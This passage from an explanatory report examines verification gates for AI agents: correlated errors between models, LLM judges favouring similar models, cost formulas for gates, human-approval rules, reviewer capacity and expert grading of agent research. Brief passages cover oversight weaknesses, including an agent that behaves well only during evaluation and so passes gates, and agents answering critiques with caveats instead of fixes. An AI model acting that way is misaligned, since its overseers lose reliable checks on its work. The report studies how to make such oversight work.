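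The dispute was also about the burden of proof. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that versions fail independently at the very high reliability life-critical software needs, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify assuming it. Their argument is compatible with Hatton's view, since extra versions may help even if engineers can't calculate how much by multiplying failure rates.

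### The same experiment with coding agents

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making extra versions cheap. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests.

On the million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Using programs from different agent systems did little to prevent shared failures. In 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems where both programs failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

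Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The specification required a check on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also attributes the 1986 result partly to shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications. In the hospital project, replacing "records" with "patients" in the plan would remove the ambiguity for both the agent and the verifier.

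Ron and colleagues also tested every group of three programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they regard as strong evidence for the method. Most of that improvement seems to come from outvoting one very bad program, which produced 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures and which the other two members of a group could usually overrule. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

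### Do language models give the same wrong answers?

The largest measurements come from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

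These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so they are not values of r. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people choose them too.

Models agreed more often in their errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. But models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

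More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these shared features. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compared how often two models agreed with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

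The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions by both being right. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups.

Faulty answer keys might explain part of this trend. If the official answer is wrong, accurate models will all give the true answer and be marked wrong together. Goel and colleagues did check whether harder questions explained the trend, and found that they explained little of it.

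Less bad work can get through even when the agent's and verifier's errors become more similar. Suppose both err 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3. They then err together in 8.8% of cases. If better models reduce both error rates to 5% but raise the correlation to 0.6, they err together in only 3.1% of cases. The project is safer because the agent is better, but the gate is less useful because the verifier now misses 62% of the agent's errors instead of 44%.

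### Do judges favour models like themselves?

A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, in some cases especially if they came from its own company. Each judge also underestimated stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it got wrong.

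Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide whether free-text answers were correct, without a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that judges generally gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

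A judge might also prefer its own style of writing. This is hard to measure because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a strong model may give its own answers high marks because they are good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids the problem by comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias, which was about 8% smaller when the judges could see them.

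Some models underrate their own answers. In *UDA* (2025), self-preference bias on one set of questions ranged from −38% to +90%. The preference can also extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that also process images and found positive preference scores for nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models.

A gate usually checks one piece of work against fixed criteria, which should leave less room for stylistic preference than ranking several answers, but the verifier may still favor its own work. In the medical study, the bias was no weaker without a scoring guide, and earlier research it cites found self-preference even with fully objective criteria.

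### Does a fresh context help?

The simplest way to separate a verifier from the agent is to start the same model in a new session. The verifier receives the work but not the conversation that produced it, so the agent's earlier reasoning can't influence it. But it has the same training as the agent and may misread the same source, as StateAct's gate did even though it wasn't given the agent's account.

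*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its reports that were right.

The same model scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also found much the same errors in both. A second round of review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session. Owners who want another review from the same model should therefore at least start a new session.

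### Does a different model help?

In Song's main comparison, two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair missed the other 65 of the 150 errors. By the joint-error formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.31 between the two reviewers' misses, so their misses differed but were far from independent.

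GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, but the difference was not significant. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program matched the reviewers' findings to descriptions in Korean and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. Song also reports that the records of Claude's reviews lack the raw output, so nobody can check them fully.

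A verifier's capability seems to matter at least as much as its difference from the agent. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a complete program, changed or unchanged.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
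|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 failing programs, so a model can find real defects in its own work. In one case, it restored values that its draft had wrongly deleted from a data structure. Xiang and colleagues did not compare review with a completely new attempt, so some of the other fixes may have come from a second try.

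The last row shows the danger of choosing a reviewer only because it is different. GPT-5.5 was weaker at programming than Claude, and it broke more of Claude's programs than it fixed. In one case, it replaced a correct method with one that failed. A verifier that only gives verdicts cannot break the work, but the same poor judgement would lead it to reject correct work. More elaborate instructions may not help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that they can make a model more likely to criticise correct code.

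Many warnings against using the same model to write and review work rest on reasoning rather than measurement. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, but concedes that a model family may overlook the security faults it tends to produce. This concern is plausible and fits the general evidence on correlated errors, although Xiang and colleagues' results show that the blind spot is far from complete.

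### Different information

A verifier can also differ from the agent in what it knows. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues on logical grounds that a reviewer without an external specification checks the code "against itself, not against intent". Song's results seem at first to contradict this. When Song withheld the original request from the reviewers, GPT-5.4's score fell only from 32.3% to 32.1%, and two weaker models scored two to three points higher. Song did not test whether these changes were significant.

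The conflict probably comes from the kinds of error involved. Many of Song's planted errors were false statements or internal contradictions, which a reader can spot without knowing the request. Code that splits the hospital's file by admission can be consistent and still be wrong, but a reader can tell only from the plan, which requires a split by patient. The verifier therefore needs the plan and the source file, but not the agent's explanation of why the split is correct, which could lead it to the same mistake.

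### Running the work instead of reading it

A verifier that runs a program can observe the program's behaviour instead of predicting it from the code. Xiang and colleagues expect reviewers to do better if they can run tests, but did not try it. The best support comes from the comparison described earlier, in which a program found every planted fault and a model judge given the same evidence missed more than a third. None of these studies compares running the work with using a different model on the same defects, so the common advice to prefer execution still rests partly on judgement.

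Running the programs can also miss faults. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the 200 tests removed five programs that crashed and four that gave wrong results, but 21 programs with faults passed. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Even the worst program, which failed on about 1% of inputs, had a 12% chance of passing. Tests aimed at unusual cases, such as patients with many admissions, would be more likely to expose a rare fault.

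The expected results must also come from a source other than the agent's interpretation. Otherwise the test may only repeat the agent's check from the earlier example, confirming that no admission appears in both sets.

The hospital can check whether a model judge shares its agent's mistakes by having it also judge work with similar defects from an agent built on a different model. Suppose the judge misses 40% of the defects in the first agent's work. If it also misses about 40% in the second agent's work, it is probably just too lenient. If it misses only 15%, it probably has the same blind spots as the first agent, and the hospital should look for a different verifier. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend using known answers to measure a judge's errors separately for each model it assesses.

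## Where should gates stand, and which need a person?

Measuring a verifier's errors takes time and money, and so does every check it makes. Project owners therefore have to decide which phase boundaries need a gate and which gates need a person's attention.

### The cost test

Moreira considers gates worthwhile if they cost less in total than the errors that would otherwise go undetected, with each error's cost multiplied by its probability. This is generous to the gates, because it assumes that they catch every error and never refuse good work. A stricter test for a single gate is

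C + (1 − d) × f × R < d × s × (L − R)

Here C is the cost of the check, and d is the chance that the work is defective. The gate catches a share s of defective work and rejects a share f of good work. R is the cost of repeating the phase now, and L is the cost of a defect found later.

Owners seldom know these quantities beforehand. Moreira points out that few have the records of past defects they would need to estimate d, and that L depends on when someone finds the defect, which gates change. Impressions are less reliable than records. In a 2025 METR trial that Moreira cites, 16 experienced developers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower.

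Comparing projects with and without gates would supply some of the missing numbers. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (November 2026) follows nine features through seven projects, but all seven projects, like Moreira's, ran with the controls on.

Moreira argues, without data, that a shortened version of IACDM's first phase takes perhaps 20 minutes, while misunderstanding a complex problem can cause hours or days of rework. Owners should therefore use the full method unless they are confident that the project is simple. The 20-minute figure is a recollection, and nobody has tested how much rework the phase saves.

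### Two boundaries in the hospital project

Suppose the hospital's data gate costs $500, mostly for the analyst who compares cases with patients' notes. As before, 30% of datasets are defective, and the gate catches 90% of those and rejects 5% of good ones. Repeating the phase costs $1,000, and a defect found after the report costs $20,000.

The exit criterion at the next boundary is that a second run of the experiment gives the same predictions. Suppose 5% of experiments would fail this test, and finding the fault later would cost $10,000 more than fixing it now. The hospital could repeat the whole experiment or only the predictions for one patient in twenty. For simplicity, we assume neither check rejects good work.

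| | Data gate | Full second run | Small second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, including false refusals | $535 | $3,000 | $150 |
| Share of defects caught | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Expected saving | $5,130 | $450 | $300 |
| Worth having? | Yes | No | Yes |

The figures are invented, so their exact values matter less than how far they are from the break-even points. The data gate would still be worth running if only about 3% of datasets were defective, so the hospital doesn't need a precise estimate of the defect rate. The full second run would be worth doing only if at least a third of experiments were faulty.

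*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a similar rule for choosing between a weaker and a stronger check on a step's input. The stronger one is worth buying if its extra cost is at most

λ × (1 − g) × μ × (increase in the share of bad inputs caught)

where λ is the cost of a wrong result, μ is the chance that the input is bad, and g is the chance that the step goes wrong by itself. A perfect check on the input cannot prevent the step's own errors. If the hospital's agent often made mistakes in the analysis itself, better data checks would do little about them, and the money would be better spent on a gate after the analysis.

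The rule holds only while μ stays fixed. Stronger early gates let fewer bad inputs reach later ones, which makes the later gates less valuable. Two gates that are each worth having alone may therefore not both be worth having, so the owners should compare the total cost of whole arrangements.

### How far apart should the checks be?

If checks are too frequent, the project spends most of its budget on them. If they are too rare, each refusal throws away a lot of work. Zhao and colleagues calculate the expected cost of a task with n steps when a perfect verifier checks after every k steps and a refusal sends the agent back to the previous check. If each step fails with probability ε and a check costs as much as c steps, the total is

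(n / k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

For 100 steps, a 2% failure rate and a check that costs as much as five steps, the formula gives these totals:

| Steps between checks | Expected cost, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 612 |
| 5 | 221 |
| 10 | 184 |
| 20 | 187 |
| 50 | 302 |
| 100 | 792 |

Checking every 10 to 20 steps works about equally well here, while the extremes take several times as much work. If a check took as much work as 100 steps, as a person's might, the best interval would grow to about 36 steps. The formula suggests splitting a very long phase that has only one gate at the end, although a project's phases are not equal steps and real verifiers are not perfect.

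*When Should Users Check?* (2025) places human checks to minimise the user's time. At each checkpoint, the user looks at the result. If it is wrong, they search back through the steps for the first error, correct it and have the agent redo the rest. With fewer checkpoints, the user is interrupted less often but has to search through more steps to find an error.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) compared gate placements in an experiment. Four agents worked in sequence to produce a report, and a program checked the numbers after every handoff, only at the end, or not at all. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors remained at the end. Checking only at the end reduced this by just 2.3 percentage points, while checking after every handoff reduced it to 16.2%.

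The final check could only detect errors, because no later agent remained to correct them. The arrangements therefore differed in more than timing, which the paper treats as the only difference. A final gate that could send the work back would probably have done better, though it would have meant repeating several stages. The intermediate checks also passed corrections forward instead of stopping the chain, so they were weaker than phase gates.

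Checking everything can be very expensive. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that verification multiplied costs by up to 28.9 on an instruction-following benchmark and 53.2 on a coding one. Its system therefore checks only the steps where an error would do most harm. To save time, it also starts the next step while the verifier is still working, and undoes that step if the verifier rejects the earlier one.

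The hospital could start its experiment early in this way because it can delete the predictions if the data turn out to be flawed. It could not safely buy the new method while the verifier was still reading the report.

### Can the project go back?

Wang and Qi decide when a person must approve a change based partly on whether it can be undone. Their platform improves agents automatically by changing their instructions, tools, skills or model weights. For example, if records show that an airline agent cancels bookings without asking, the platform might add "confirm before any cancellation" to its instructions.

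They call a change *recoverable* to the extent that the owners can undo it easily. This depends on whether reverting needs a new approval and on how much of the old behaviour returns. They also measure the *blast radius*, the share of tasks whose outcome changed while the new version was in use. Their rule combines recoverability with verifier strength, which is how closely a verifier agrees with a trusted reference.

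| | Old version kept | Old version lost |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier strength measured and adequate | The change may proceed unattended | A person signs |
| Verifier strength low or unmeasured | A person signs | A person signs |

The platform needs both a strong verifier and a saved copy of the old version. Even a strong verifier occasionally passes a bad change, and without the old version, the platform would have to write a new one and have it approved by the same verifier that made the mistake. With a weak verifier, the platform would keep installing bad changes and removing them, even if it had saved the old version.

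Wang and Qi tested the rule's assumptions about recovery by changing an airline agent's instructions. Because outcomes vary by chance, they first ran an unchanged agent twice, and the two runs agreed on 95% of the test tasks. After a change, restoring the stored instructions also gave 95% agreement with the original agent. They then hid the original instructions and had a model write three replacements. Agents using these replacements agreed with the original on only 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for an unchanged agent on the same tasks.

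The first result is almost true by definition, since the restored instructions were identical to the old ones. The second is more informative, but the three replacements were similar to each other, so they count as little more than one attempt. The platform's gate also rejected all three, so the experiment shows what would have happened if the gate had accepted them.

Three approved changes affected more tasks than the average results suggested. While in use, they altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond the normal variation between runs. Twenty outcomes went from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so an owner who watched only the success rate would have seen almost no change.

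The rule lets a change to an agent's instructions proceed unattended because the old text can be restored, but restoring it doesn't recall a refund that the agent has already paid. Wang and Qi recognise this and recommend tracking such effects where the agent uses its tools, but the rule itself doesn't limit how much damage a change can do.

They did not test updates to model weights. Their platform keeps the old weights and could restore them, but it still requires a person to approve these updates. The only available verifier is a model judge, and a judge of that kind had failed silently elsewhere on the platform. They also exclude adversarial and misaligned agents. An agent that behaved well only during evaluation could satisfy both conditions and still do harm.

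The rule has no general threshold for an adequate verifier. In the study's data, weak verifiers began to choose worse changes at a strength of 0.41 when the gate averaged 60 runs, 0.56 with 30 runs and 0.49 with 15. A phase gate usually judges one piece of work, so the hospital would have to set its own threshold based on how much harm a false pass would do.

### Verification levels for skills

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) draws a similar distinction but reaches a different rule. A *skill* is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Metere argues that people who are asked to approve every irreversible action start approving automatically, so the system should ask less often about skills that someone has already verified. Each skill has one of four verification levels.

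| Level | Basis | Irreversible actions that need case-by-case approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All |
| Declared | A trusted person vouches for a list of actions the skill may take | Those outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed trials with agents that push for destructive actions | Those outside the list |
| Formal | A machine-checked proof that the skill keeps to its list | Those outside the list |

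The owners set the level before the session, and the agent can't raise it or edit the skill. Actions that the system can roll back go ahead at every level. The paper is inconsistent about actions outside the list, since one passage forbids them and another requires approval for them.

Wang and Qi want a person to sign off on every irreversible step, however good the verifier, whereas Metere lets a declared skill send an email or delete a file because someone vouched for that skill earlier. Metere's rule makes sense for frequent actions with limited consequences. Wang and Qi's stricter rule is more practical at phase boundaries, which come up only a few times in a project and so are less likely to exhaust the reviewer.

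The evidence for Metere's levels is also thin. To qualify as tested, a skill must leave a log that matches the changes in the files, with an approved action for every change and vice versa. In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison raised no false alarms and missed no faults. But Metere inserted only kinds of fault that the comparison detects by definition, and admits that an approved action with the wrong content would pass. If the hospital's agent had permission to write the test set, a contaminated test set would still match the log. Metere's company also makes the software used as the example.

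### Which of the hospital's gates need a person?

Wang and Qi wrote their rule for changes to agents, but its two conditions can be applied to the results of phases.

| Gate after | Can the hospital go back? | Has anyone measured the verifier? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Yes | No, the choice of question is a matter of judgement | A person |
| Data preparation | Yes, from stored copies | Yes, on correct and damaged datasets | Programs, with the analyst's sample as evidence |
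| Experiment | Yes | Yes, on runs with known faults | A program |
| Analysis | Yes | Yes for the figures, no for the conclusion | A program for the figures, a person for the conclusion |
| Report | Not once the hospital has acted on it | No | A person |

The same person could judge the conclusion and the report together, since the hospital can still withdraw the conclusion before acting on it. That leaves two substantial human decisions per project, compared with human decisions at seven of the eight gates in IACDM.

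The second column depends on what the agent may do during each phase. If it could send patient records to an outside company during data preparation, the hospital would have to block that action or require a person's approval first, because restoring a stored copy would not undo the disclosure.

### How much can people review?

A plan that assigns a person to a gate fails if that person has no time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

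Output per developer roughly doubled in ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

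The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and they checked the extra work less carefully or not at all.

Quality did not obviously fall at the company. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps the automated reviews were good enough, or the lost human reviews had caught few serious faults. The researchers warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. They studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and the review figures show a trend but not its cause.

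Other software data point to the same bottleneck. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which autonomous agents raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. Reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) reported more pressure from the volume of AI-written pull requests.

The source of the pressure varies, however. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) found that documents about agents and code review mentioned a shortage of review capacity more often than any other problem. But none of the nine documents by project maintainers mentioned volume. In all nine, the maintainers complained about contributors' conduct, and in seven they complained about accountability.

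An automated reviewer may not reduce people's workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot reviewer and found that after projects adopted it, pull requests from people rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%. Maintainers' overall workload also rose. Faster feedback may have encouraged more submissions.

*The End of Code Review* concludes that requiring people to review everything agents write is a dead end, because it neither scales nor gives real assurance. Results from He et al. support the claim that it doesn't scale. The claim that it gives no real assurance is less certain, because hurried approvals are weak evidence of what careful review can achieve.

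He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity in advance, which includes setting targets for review depth and deciding which changes can go through without a person. At the hospital, if a careful review of a plan takes three hours and the statistician has 30 hours a month, the gate can handle ten plans a month. When agents produce twenty, the controller should make ten wait, because otherwise the statistician will probably give each plan half the attention it needs.

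### When experts judged agents' research

The case for spending that time early comes partly from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

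The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and produced a few findings that interested the authors, but had drawn broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets. One agent tried several signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

AI reviewers flagged many of the same problems. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. It also listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied too heavily on its recommendation. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the stricter tools identified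 bad research or would have rejected any paper.

Kirgis and colleagues also set up their own gate. In trial runs, the agents had settled on an approach too early, so in the main runs the researchers barred them from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent, a second model working for the first, judged that they had explored enough. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

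An expert reviewing the work at the tenth hour could have questioned that choice with more than 100 hours left. Nobody tested this, and an expert might have been wrong to insist on the original aim. But by the time the authors saw the finished papers, they could only reject them.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers to the questions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ran into much the same problems, but developers have released stronger models since. Experts who had already spent months on the same question took days to do the reviews. Few projects can spare that much expert time at every phase boundary, so the hospital should save its statistician's longest review for the plan, before the agent builds four phases on it.
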